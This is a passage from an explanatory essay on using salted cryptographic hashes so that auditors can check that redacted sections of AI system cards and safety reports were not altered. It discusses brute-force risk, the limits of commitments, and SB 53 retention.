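3. Two years later, it gives r and R to an auditor, who repeats the calculation and compares the answer with the printed c.
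4. If the strings match, the auditor compares R with the public version, to check that the visible text is the same and that each redaction hides what the note describes.

If the company had reported that its model answered 52 of 80 questions but changed the figure to 42 in the copy it gave the auditor, the strings would no longer match.

The random value matters more in biology than it might elsewhere. Suppose the company left it out and hashed only the full text of the redacted paragraph. Readers can see all of the paragraph except the search tool and the type of fault. If there are 50 plausible names for the tool and 200 for the fault, there are 10,000 possible paragraphs. A laptop could hash them all in under a second, and the match would reveal both secrets. In a real report, the missing words might be the name of a pathogen, and the list of candidates might be shorter. With the random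 value included, a guesser would also have to find the right one of 2²⁵⁶ possible numbers, which is far too many to try.

A company could also make a separate commitment for each redaction, each with its own random value. It could then show one passage to a specialist, or publish it once the danger had passed, without exposing the others.

Until somebody opens the commitment, the public learns only that the company has fixed on some text. Afterwards, the auditor can tell the public that the text is unchanged, but this doesn't show that the text is true. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. If Volkswagen had published a hash of those results, the results would have matched it. The public also can't tell from a commitment whether a passage needed to be secret, because the string looks the same whether the redacted passage describes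 a pathogen or an embarrassing score.

Commitments can also fail in more ordinary ways. A company could commit to several versions of the report and later reveal the most flattering one, so it should print a single commitment string per document in the system card itself. If the company loses the random value used in the commitment, nobody can check the text against the string. Saving the report in a new file format can also break the match without changing a word, and an auditor might not be able to tell this from tampering.

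The method would be most useful alongside a human reviewer. Documents often change during review, as Anthropic's and METR's both did in October 2025. A reviewer who quoted the string in an attestation would identify exactly which draft the attestation covered.

Publishing a cryptographic hash of the unredacted text would also suit SB 53's five-year retention rule. The hash would add one line to the system card, and the Attorney General could use it to check that a text obtained by subpoena was the one the company had on release day. It would not help if the company had thrown the text away.
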